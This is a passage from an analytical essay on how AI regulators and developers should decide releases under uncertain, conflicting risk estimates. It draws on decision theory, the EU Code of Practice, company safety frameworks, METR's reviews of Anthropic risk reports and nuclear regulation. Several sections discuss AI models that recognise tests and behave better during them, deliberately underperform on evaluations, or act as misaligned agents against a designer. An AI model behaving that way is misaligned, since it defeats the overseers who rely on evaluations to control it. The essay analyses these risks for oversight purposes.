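| Releasing a system that is not yet in use | 18 more deaths than withholding it | Keep withholding |
| Withdrawing a system that is already in use | 29 more deaths than leaving it | Leave it in use |

The first row is the maxmin comparison. In the second, the regulator releases the system only if doing so cannot make things worse. Release could lead to 20 deaths when delay would have led to only 2, so the regulator withholds the system. In the third row, the regulator applies the same standard to a withdrawal and keeps the system in use, because withdrawing it could lead to 30 deaths while preventing one. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the decision depends entirely on whether the system is already in use.

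These methods can conflict only if the priors disagree about which option is better. If releasing is better under every prior, its worst case is better too. For instance, a more capable system might be both more dangerous and more useful, so that there are only two plausible cases: releasing causes 1 death and withholding causes 2, or releasing causes 20 and withholding causes 30. Releasing is better in both cases, so the default no longer matters. A regulator therefore needs joint estimates of risk and benefit rather than a separate range for each.

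Comparing worst cases may give no guidance to someone who can imagine both an unlimited disaster that a system would cause and another that it would prevent. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that when the old policy and the new one can both be arbitrarily bad, every decision rule is typically optimal under maxmin, which ranks options by their worst outcomes.

### Keeping the status quo

In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986, Bewley (2002) drops the assumption that a rational person can rank any two options. One option is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every prior. If the priors disagree, neither option is better. Bewley then adds an explicit default, *inertia*, under which a person keeps the status quo unless they prefer an alternative.

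Without inertia, choices between unranked options would be arbitrary, and someone could exploit a person who kept switching. The theory may also explain why people who disagree rarely bet with each other. They will bet only if one person's lowest probability for the event is above the other's highest. But Bewley concedes that inertia is an extra assumption, which rational people may adopt but which does not follow from rationality.

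Gilboa and colleagues observe that criminal courts work in a similar way. A court convicts only if it can justify the verdict beyond reasonable doubt, and otherwise the default is "not guilty". Civil courts treat the two sides more equally and have no such default. Requiring developers to prove their systems safe makes withholding the default, much as acquittal is in criminal law.

The default could also favour change. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) sets Bewley's rule beside *justifiable* preferences, under which an option is acceptable if it is at least as good as the alternative under *one* prior. A developer could then release the system on the first evaluator's estimate alone. This rule always permits some choice, but a series of permitted changes can lead to a worse system. Suppose a hospital's current system causes 10 expected deaths, a replacement causes between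 1 and 20 depending on the prior, and a third system causes 15. The hospital can justify moving to the replacement because it might cause only 1 death, then to the third system because the replacement might cause 20. It ends up with a system that is worse than its original under every prior. Bewley's rule prevents this because it requires each change to be an improvement under every prior.

The rule often blocks change. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) calls agreement in every scenario a demanding standard that leaves many pairs of options unranked, and compares it with one stricter rule and one more permissive rule. Manski also objects, in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, that a society that defers to the status quo may never learn the merits of innovations. If disagreement about a system can be resolved only by using it, the disagreement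 keeps the system out of use and so remains unresolved.

The status quo for AI is also unclear. Developers disagree about the baseline for marginal risk, and under Bewley's rule the choice of baseline can determine the outcome.

### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

A regulator can have good reasons to delay a release without disliking ambiguity or favouring the status quo. We can show this with ordinary expected values in Gans's two-period model. Suppose a system saves ten lives a year but may have a hidden flaw that would kill 1,000 people a year. The regulator puts the probability of the flaw at 0.87%, the average of the three estimates, and weights second-year lives at 90% of first-year lives. A year of either use or laboratory testing would reveal the flaw.

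| Plan | Expected net lives saved over two years |
|---|---|
| Release now, withdraw if the flaw appears | 10.3 |
| Test for a year, then release if there is no flaw | 8.9 |
| Release now with no possibility of withdrawal | 2.5 |

If the regulator can withdraw the system, it should release it now. If it cannot, it should wait, even though the risk is below the 1% limit. Let $b$ be the yearly benefit, $d$ the yearly damage if the flaw exists, and $\delta$ the weight on the second year. Releasing permanently beats waiting only when

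$$(1+\delta)(b - pd) > \delta(1-p)\,b, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{b}{(1+\delta)d - \delta b},$$

which is about 0.53% here, roughly half the original limit.

Irreversibility alone does not lower the limit. If the regulator could learn nothing by waiting, the best choice would be the same in both years and the limit would still be $b/d$, or 1%. Waiting can be worthwhile because the regulator may learn something while it can still act on it. In this example, a test that never wrongly flags a safe system has to catch at least 17% of flawed ones to justify the delay. A test that catches only 5% because flawed systems recognise it would not be worth waiting for.

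Learning can also favour an earlier release. If only actual use can reveal the flaw, and the regulator can withdraw the system, Gans's equations raise the limit to

$$\frac{(1+\delta)b}{d+\delta b} \approx 1.88\%.$$

A regulator may then accept an expected loss in the first year in exchange for the information. If the release is irreversible and only use can reveal the flaw, the best choice in the model is a partial release between these extremes. At a probability of exactly 1%, the best share to release is one half.

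The case for learning by release is weaker for rare catastrophes. Gans assumes that a full release reveals any flaw within one period, but in the earlier example, a year without a disaster barely changed the weights on the three evaluators. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) warns that when harms are rare and extreme, the absence of disasters makes people increasingly optimistic. A learning process that produces such optimism is its worst case for a regulator. It finds that hard quotas protect against this case, but a simple tax on research and development does not.

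Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study adoption across a whole economy. A disaster may reveal that the technology has harmful uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more optimistic that the technology is safe, whether or not anyone uses it. Gradual adoption is the best policy, even for a risk-neutral planner. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's abilities, faster progress can justify *slower* adoption, because a disaster would do more damage while a short delay gives up little of the long-run benefits. The conclusion depends on the assumption that people learn without using the technology, which Gans reverses.

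### Harm to people who did not choose it

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies may adopt a technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. If a developer in the running example received the whole benefit but bore only a tenth of the harm, it would want to release the system at any risk below 10%, instead of 1%. This is a good argument against letting developers set their own thresholds, but it does not show that a regulator should prefer to withhold, because a regulator who counts everyone's losses has already corrected the problem. Delay also harms people who had no say in it, such as patients who die because a useful system arrives late.

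The regulator can favour withholding on these grounds only if it holds that causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent an equal one. It could build this view into the threshold by counting each death the system causes as twice as bad as a death from delay, which would halve the limit to 0.5%. The three evaluators' average of 0.87% would then exceed the limit, so the regulator would not need to use the worst case to justify withholding.

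### Delegating to an AI that may be misaligned

A regulator may have choices other than release and refusal. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, model a designer who can limit what an AI is allowed to do. The AI decides which patients receive a risky treatment. The designer gains 1 for each patient the treatment helps, loses 1 for each patient it harms, and gets zero for each patient left untreated. The AI is either *aligned* and maximises the designer's payoff, or *misaligned* and minimises it, and the designer does not know which.

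The designer has two kinds of control. A *treatment rate* fixes the share of patients who receive the treatment, while the AI chooses who they are. An *input restriction* limits how much the AI's data can reveal about who will benefit. In Fudenberg and Liang's main example, the treatment would help 4/9 of patients, and the designer follows the Hurwicz rule with a weight of 5/8 on the worst case:

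| Design | Best case | Worst case | Weighted payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat 4/9 of patients, unrestricted inputs | 4/9 | −4/9 | −1/9 |
| Treat 1/6 of patients, unrestricted inputs | 1/6 | −1/6 | −1/24 |
| Treat 1/6 of patients, restricted inputs | 1/6 | −1/18 | 1/36 |

An AI with unrestricted inputs can identify exactly which patients will benefit from treatment, so it can select only those patients if it is aligned and only the others if it is misaligned. Lowering the treatment rate reduces the best-case gain and the worst-case loss equally. Fudenberg and Liang call the best available combinations of best-case and worst-case payoffs the *risk-reward frontier*. If the designer can vary only the treatment rates, the frontier is a straight line on which each unit of best-case gain lowers the worst-case payoff by one unit, so a designer who puts more than half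 the weight on the worst case does better without the AI.

Treatment rates still protect the designer. Without them, a misaligned AI could treat the 5/9 of patients whom treatment would harm. An earlier version of the model, in Fudenberg and Liang (2025), had no treatment rates. The AI reported how patients' attributes related to the benefits of treatment, and the designer acted on the report. If 40% of patients needed treatment, a misaligned AI could get the other 60% treated instead. With the rate fixed at 40%, it could get at most 40% of patients wrongly treated.

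Input restrictions improve the trade-off itself. In the last row of the table, any group of patients that the AI can identify has a success rate between 1/3 and 1. A misaligned AI therefore has to help at least a third of the patients it treats, while an aligned AI can still choose patients who are certain to benefit. At most 1/6 of patients can be in that group, because the overall success rate is 4/9 and the other 5/6 must have a success rate of at least 1/3. The designer gains 1/6 in the best case and loses only 1/18 in the worst.

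The best restriction is one-sided. The designer should allow data that identify clear successes and limit data that identify clear failures if the treatment is unlikely to help, and do the reverse if it is likely to help. As the weight on the worst case rises, the designer stops relying on the AI first for groups whose success rates are far from one half, and last for those close to it. The AI can help more near one half because the designer's own best guess is least useful there.

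This example has equal stakes, unlike a decision about a possible catastrophe. Fudenberg and Liang extend the model to treatments whose harm exceeds their benefit. If a failed treatment were 99 times as bad as a successful one was good, the designer acting alone would treat only patients with at least a 99% chance of success, which matches the earlier 1% limit. The designer would then use the AI only if the weight on the worst case was below 1%, assuming unrestricted inputs and a success rate below one half.

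The model deliberately uses an extreme case in which the AI knows everything about the patients and is either perfectly aligned or perfectly hostile. Its worst case also assumes the least favourable facts about the data. The designer must know how much the permitted data could reveal. This is hard to know when the AI may find patterns nobody else has noticed, and the protection weakens if the designer underestimates what the AI can infer.

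*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) bases the choice to delegate on the designer's beliefs about the AI's values, accuracy and reach, rather than on the worst case. It finds that delegating every decision to an AI with different values requires near-perfect alignment, but delegating particular kinds of task can be rational even when the AI is moderately misaligned. By this analysis, a regulator could reasonably approve a system for some uses while refusing a general release.

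## What do current AI rules and risk models do with uncertainty and disagreement?

In the running example, a regulator sets a 1% limit, but developers set their own limits under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Commitment 4 of the Code covers *systemic risks*, such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control over AI. A developer that signs the Code must describe in advance how it will decide whether each of these risks is acceptable, usually by defining tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also apply a safety margin, and it may release the model only if it finds each risk and the overall risk acceptable.

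The Code is a voluntary way to comply with binding duties in the EU AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. A company that has not signed must show by other means that it complies. The duties took effect in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission can fine providers from August 2026.

### How large is a safety margin?

The margin has to allow for changes in the sources of risk, flaws in the assessment and failures of the safeguards. For example, a model may become more capable after release, testers may not have found the full extent of its abilities, or attackers may get around its filters.

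A developer could put the margin into the limit or into the set of priors. For a single yes-or-no harm, the two come to the same thing. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the distribution could be anything, an estimate $p$ meets a limit $L$ when

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon \le L, \quad \text{or} \quad p \le \frac{L-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

With a 1% limit and $\varepsilon = 0.5\%$, the developer would get the same result by keeping its estimate and lowering the limit to about 0.50%. The two methods differ when one limit applies to several systems. A lower limit is equally strict for a machine whose risk is known from millions of trials and for a new AI system, whereas the set can be widened for the new system alone. The Code ties the margin to uncertainty about the particular risk, so widening the set fits its purpose better.

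The three allowances can also add up to more than a developer expects. Suppose a harm has a 0.1% chance if the safeguards hold and a 5% chance if they fail, and the initial estimate assumes that they hold:

| Allowance | Assessed risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10% |
| The model becomes twice as dangerous after the assessment | 0.20% |
| The safeguards have a 10% chance of failing | 0.59% |
| The analysis has a 0.5% chance of being worthless | 0.60% |
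| All three | 1.67% |

Each allowance alone leaves the system well under a 1% limit, but the three together do not. The Code lists all three sources of doubt and requires only that the margin be appropriate to the risk. It doesn't specify how large the margin should be, how to combine its parts, whose estimate counts when evaluators disagree, or how separate risks make up the overall one.

### What companies do with uncertain evidence

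Most company frameworks apply their margins to capabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds for what a model can do, not for the resulting risk.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework includes a margin for growth. The company sets an "alert threshold" on its tests, meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level of capability before the next round of testing. If the company tests every three months and its best guess is that scores will rise by five points a month, the alert has to be at least 15 points below the critical level. If it plans for a worst case of ten points a month, the alert has to be at least 30 points below.

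OpenAI's 2025 framework starts with automated tests whose scores indicate whether a model may have crossed a threshold. More thorough tests can follow, and an internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence. The group combines the results using its own judgement instead of a formula such as a pooling rule.

Anthropic replaced much of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version relies on the company making a "strong argument" that risk is acceptable. The company publishes a report on overall risk every three to six months, and its leaders, board and trust can veto large advances in capability. Mowshowitz considers the policy a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

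*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also by Mowshowitz, recounts a dispute about this change. The critic Nathan Calvin objected that Anthropic had dropped its promise to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The old promise made stopping the default when the evidence was unclear, and without it, unclear evidence alone no longer determines what Anthropic does.

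Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states its main claims in words. For example, it states that Anthropic's models are "very unlikely" to have an unnoticed severe, pervasive misalignment, meaning that they pursue harmful aims across many situations. Climate scientists on the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change use "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10%, while US intelligence analysts use it for 5% to 20%. A regulator who wanted an upper bound on the probability could therefore read the phrase as 10% or 20%.

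Four lines of argument support the "very unlikely" claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how Anthropic trained these models, and tests of their alignment. Each alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Whether together they justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability of misalignment, and each line alone would lower it to 25%, dividing the odds by three. If the four lines are independent, they divide the odds by 81 and leave a probability of about 1.2%. If they all have the same weakness and amount to one piece of evidence, the probability stays at 25%.

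One possible shared weakness is that models may recognise tests and behave better in them. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also disagreed with Anthropic mainly on this point when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in March. METR doubted that the alignment tests were sensitive enough to detect a problem in a model that knew it was being tested.

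### From a scenario to an expected loss

Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, offer a more quantitative alternative. They have tried it mainly on cyberattacks, where they measure harm in dollars. The method has six steps:

1. *Choose scenarios.* Each combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their example categories give 560 combinations, which they reduce to a small representative set using past incidents, plausibility and the ways in which AI might help.
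2. *Break each scenario into quantities.* These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The chance of success is broken down further into the stages of an attack.
3. *Estimate a baseline.* Historical data and case studies show what the quantities would be with little or no use of AI.
4. *Choose indicators.* These are mostly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI models.
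5. *Estimate the effect of AI.* Experts consider a hypothetical model that can reliably solve tasks up to a given difficulty, and estimate each quantity if attackers had that model. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty.
6. *Combine the estimates.* A computer draws random values for the quantities from the experts' ranges, calculates the result and repeats this many times. This is called *Monte Carlo simulation*.

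Small changes in several quantities can have a large combined effect. Suppose 20 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs \$1 million. The expected damage is \$20 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 30 groups, 80 attempts each, 3% and \$1.2 million, the expected damage is \$86.4 million a year. The total more than quadruples, although no single quantity rises by more than 60%.

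A companion paper by Barrett and colleagues applies the method to nine cyber scenarios. According to Murray and colleagues, one of the risk models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per attacker once AI models solve nearly all of the BountyBench benchmark. They expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice, so it could be used to test the risk model. But AI capabilities and attack rates are changing at the same time, so it is hard to attribute a rise to any particular level of capability.

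### One expert at a time

For each quantity, the experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the range contains the truth. They do this alone, discuss the results as a group and then revise their estimates, without having to agree with each other.

Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random, with equal chances, and takes every quantity from that expert. This produces an equally weighted linear pool of the experts' distributions, so neither the most worried expert nor those with better track records get extra weight.

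Taking all the quantities from one expert matters because experts tend to be optimistic or pessimistic across the board. Suppose an attack has three stages. One expert gives each stage a 10% chance of success, and another gives each 90%:

- *One expert at a time.* The chances of overall success are $0.1^3 = 0.1\%$ and $0.9^3 = 72.9\%$, which average 36.5%.
- *One stage at a time.* The average for each stage is 50%, and $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$.

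The first method gives a figure nearly three times as high as the second and keeps the experts' disagreement visible. But averaging by stage can also give the higher figure. Suppose an attack has two stages, and one expert puts the chances of success at 10% and 90% while the other puts them at 90% and 10%. Both experts then put overall success at 9%, but averaging by stage gives 25%, which neither believes.

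Experts are scarce and a single scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also use language models as simulated experts. They give one model five professional profiles and take the plain average of its estimates. The simulated experts agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts, and their estimates based on two similar benchmarks were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. These results are evidence of consistency more than accuracy. The five profiles also share the same model's training and mistakes, so averaging them is much closer to consulting one evaluator than five.

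The human estimates have also been checked to some extent. In one trial, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware scenario and told a reviewer that some values might be false. The reviewer objected to all three. One was the chance that attackers succeed in running their code on the victim's machines. The original best guess was 50%, the falsified one was 85%, and the reviewer suggested 60%. This result is encouraging, but the trial had only one reviewer and three falsified values, which were far from the originals.

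The original estimates for those three stages also show how wide the uncertainty is:

| Stage of the attack | Low (5%) | Best guess | High (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on the victim's machines | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator access | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Collecting confidential files | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| All three (product) | 3.8% | 31.5% | 77% |

The last row multiplies the figures above it, and its high value is about twenty times its low one. A regulator who assumes the worst case at every stage would use the high value, 77%. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three figures are at least as high as their high values is one in 8,000, so this is much more cautious than using the 95th percentile for the attack as a whole. If the errors have a common cause, such as an overestimate of how well small businesses defend themselves, 77% is more plausible.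 The simulation can account for a common cause, but only if the modelers think to include it.

### Uncertainty about the average, not the outcome

The simulation samples different values for the quantities the experts are unsure about, but it does not simulate how damage varies by chance from year to year. The spread of its results therefore describes uncertainty about the *expected* damage, which is very different from the spread of the damage itself.

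For instance, suppose an attack would cost \$10 billion and has a yearly probability of between 0.5% and 1.5%, averaging 1%. The simulated values of expected damage then range from \$50 million to \$150 million, so the average of the worst 1% of them cannot be more than \$150 million. But the attack would happen in about one year in a hundred, so the 99% expected shortfall of the actual damage is \$10 billion. A regulator who calculated expected shortfall from the simulated values would underestimate it by a factor of about 67 or more.

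Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk when damage has a heavy tail, and recommend modelling tail risks separately. They also mention a possible two-loop extension, in which the outer loop would draw the uncertain probabilities and the inner loop would draw outcomes given those probabilities. A regulator could then compute expected shortfall for each expert and choose between the average and the maximum across experts.

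The method also leaves out routes to harm that nobody modelled. Engineers can account for these with a *leak* term, $\ell$, which is the chance that an attack succeeds in some other way. With a modelled probability of $p$, the total is

$$1 - (1-p)(1-\ell) = (1-\ell)\,p + \ell.$$

This is the contamination formula, with $\ell$ in place of $\varepsilon$. Murray and colleagues set $\ell$ to zero for simplicity, though they note that the term is important. With $p = 0.1\%$, a leak of 1% would raise the total to 1.1%, so the omitted term could contribute more to the total than everything in the model.

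They expect something similar to happen if the model includes the chance that evaluators underestimated an AI system's abilities, either because the evaluators made too little effort or because the system deliberately performed badly. Such a mistake would lower the estimates in every scenario at once, and they think its probability would outweigh every other number in the model.

### Two evaluators who agree that risk is low

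In October, METR published a review of Anthropic's August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the quality of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk.

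Any rule that uses only the final figures would treat this as agreement. To see what it would miss, we can write the risk as a product of three chances: that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, that such a model is misaligned, and that the safeguards then fail. The following numbers are invented:

| | Capable | Misaligned | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk if "capable" rises to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
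| Company | 20% | 2% | 25% | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| Reviewer | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% | 5% |

The two sides agree about the present model, so the average and maximum of their estimates are both 0.1%. For a more capable model, their estimates would differ by a factor of twenty, with an average of about 2.6% and a maximum of 5%. Since capability changes faster than the other factors, a regulator that records only "low" for the present model has learned little it can use to assess the next one.

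A formal rule would therefore need both sides to estimate the same event over the same period, and to give the factors as well as the product. Taking the highest value for each factor separately would not work, because it gives $20\% \times 20\% \times 50\% = 2\%$, twenty times either side's estimate for the present model.

Applying the rule would also require knowing how often the company's methods would find "low risk" when the risk is high. Suppose a regulator starts with a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the methods find low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low. If they would detect nine out of ten high risks, a finding of low risk reduces the regulator's 10% to about 1.2%. If they would detect only two out of ten, the same finding reduces it to about 8.6%. Jurkovic and colleagues doubt that the detection rate is high, so for them the company's report is much weaker evidence.

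Finally, evaluators may have seen different evidence. The METR reviewers saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside evaluator who read only the public version might have been more reassured. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review. It did not redact anything, but when a company has such a right, a regulator cannot treat the published reviews as a fair sample of all the reviews written.

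The terms of the review had changed by November, when METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI systems that automate AI research. METR had access to extensive non-public data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. The verdict was again that catastrophic risk was low, but METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

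If a threshold has plausibly been crossed, a worst-case rule would treat it as crossed, while a rule based on the most likely case might not. For an early warning, the worst-case rule is easier to defend, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a late one. Thresholds can also change. Anthropic's August report describes updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A regulator who wants to know whether the margin has shrunk would have to compare the models with both the old and new thresholds.

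In METR's earlier reviews, evaluators exchanged findings before settling on a view. In May, METR (2026) found that the February version of the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic prepared changes, and METR then published an updated review alongside the original, so readers can see which disagreements were misunderstandings and which remained.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks the discussion of outside auditors is premature given the available evidence. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or refute, and it is hard to tell whether models score well on alignment tests only because training taught them to. If Cotra is right, regulators need comparable estimates before it can matter whether they use the average or the maximum.

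### How US nuclear regulators treat an uncertain estimate

Nuclear engineers have faced a similar choice for decades. An analysis of a reactor produces a distribution of possible accident frequencies, and the regulator has to decide which point on that distribution to compare with the limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted mean estimates for its numerical safety goals in 1986, and its guidance on changes to existing plants also compares means with the limits.

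The mean is less lenient than it may seem, because these distributions are usually skewed toward high values. Suppose the median estimate for serious damage to a reactor core is 3 in 100,000 a year, the 95th percentile is ten times higher, and the distribution is lognormal (the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve). The mean is then about 8 in 100,000. The plant meets the Commission's benchmark of 1 in 10,000 on the mean but fails it on the 95th percentile, which is 3 in 10,000. If the 95th percentile is instead thirty times the median, the mean rises to about 2.5 in 10,000, and the plant fails on both.

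Greater uncertainty can raise the mean even when the median stays the same. Similarly, the three evaluators' estimates have a median of 0.5% but a mean of 0.87%. Using the mean is still neutral towards ambiguity, as is averaging the evaluators' estimates. The Commission deals with the remaining uncertainty separately from the mean, through backup systems, engineering margins and further analysis of what could change the result.

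It is stricter with some engineering calculations. To show that emergency cooling would keep the fuel below its temperature limit, analysts commonly aim for 95% confidence that the limit would hold in at least 95% of cases. By the same reasoning as for harmless trials, 59 random simulations that all stay below the limit are enough, because $0.95^{59} \approx 4.8\%$. This test protects against ordinary variation in an accident that engineers understand well. It would not show that the chance of exceeding the limit is as low as one in a million, and it assumes that the simulation is right.

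Murray and colleagues' pooled average most closely resembles the Commission's use of the mean. But the Commission combines the mean with decades of component data and strict engineering rules. An AI regulator who copied only the mean would adopt the least cautious part of the Commission's approach.

### No rule for the total

Murray and colleagues say that a decision-maker would ideally have a single figure for total risk. They do not provide one, because experts can estimate the risk only of detailed scenarios, which cover a small part of what could happen. Instead, they suggest working out what share of a wider category's risk a scenario represents, and scaling the category's limit by that share. If the limit for a category is \$1 billion of expected damage a year and a scenario represents a tenth of the risk, the scenario's limit is \$100 million. If the scenario really represents only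 a twentieth, a system at that limit would cause \$2 billion of expected damage a year across the category. The share therefore matters as much as the estimate of the scenario's damage, and nobody can measure it directly.

The gap is part of a larger set of unsolved problems. Ziosi and colleagues sort the problems at each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, into three groups: those without scientific consensus, conflicts with established practice, and failures to apply agreed methods. By this classification, how much weight to give a worried evaluator belongs in the first group. Much of the trouble with scenarios belongs in the third, since most organisations do not systematically list how people could misuse their systems. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a stage with few listed problems may just be understudied, and they leave the solutions to others.

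None of the EU Code, the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, or Murray and colleagues names a coherent risk measure. However, the expected yearly damage used by Murray and colleagues is coherent because it is an expectation under a single pooled distribution. A regulator could therefore limit it separately for each scenario and add the limits up. Murray and colleagues also want to support claims about the probability that damage exceeds a given amount. Limits on that probability are limits on value at risk, so a regulator cannot safely add them up.
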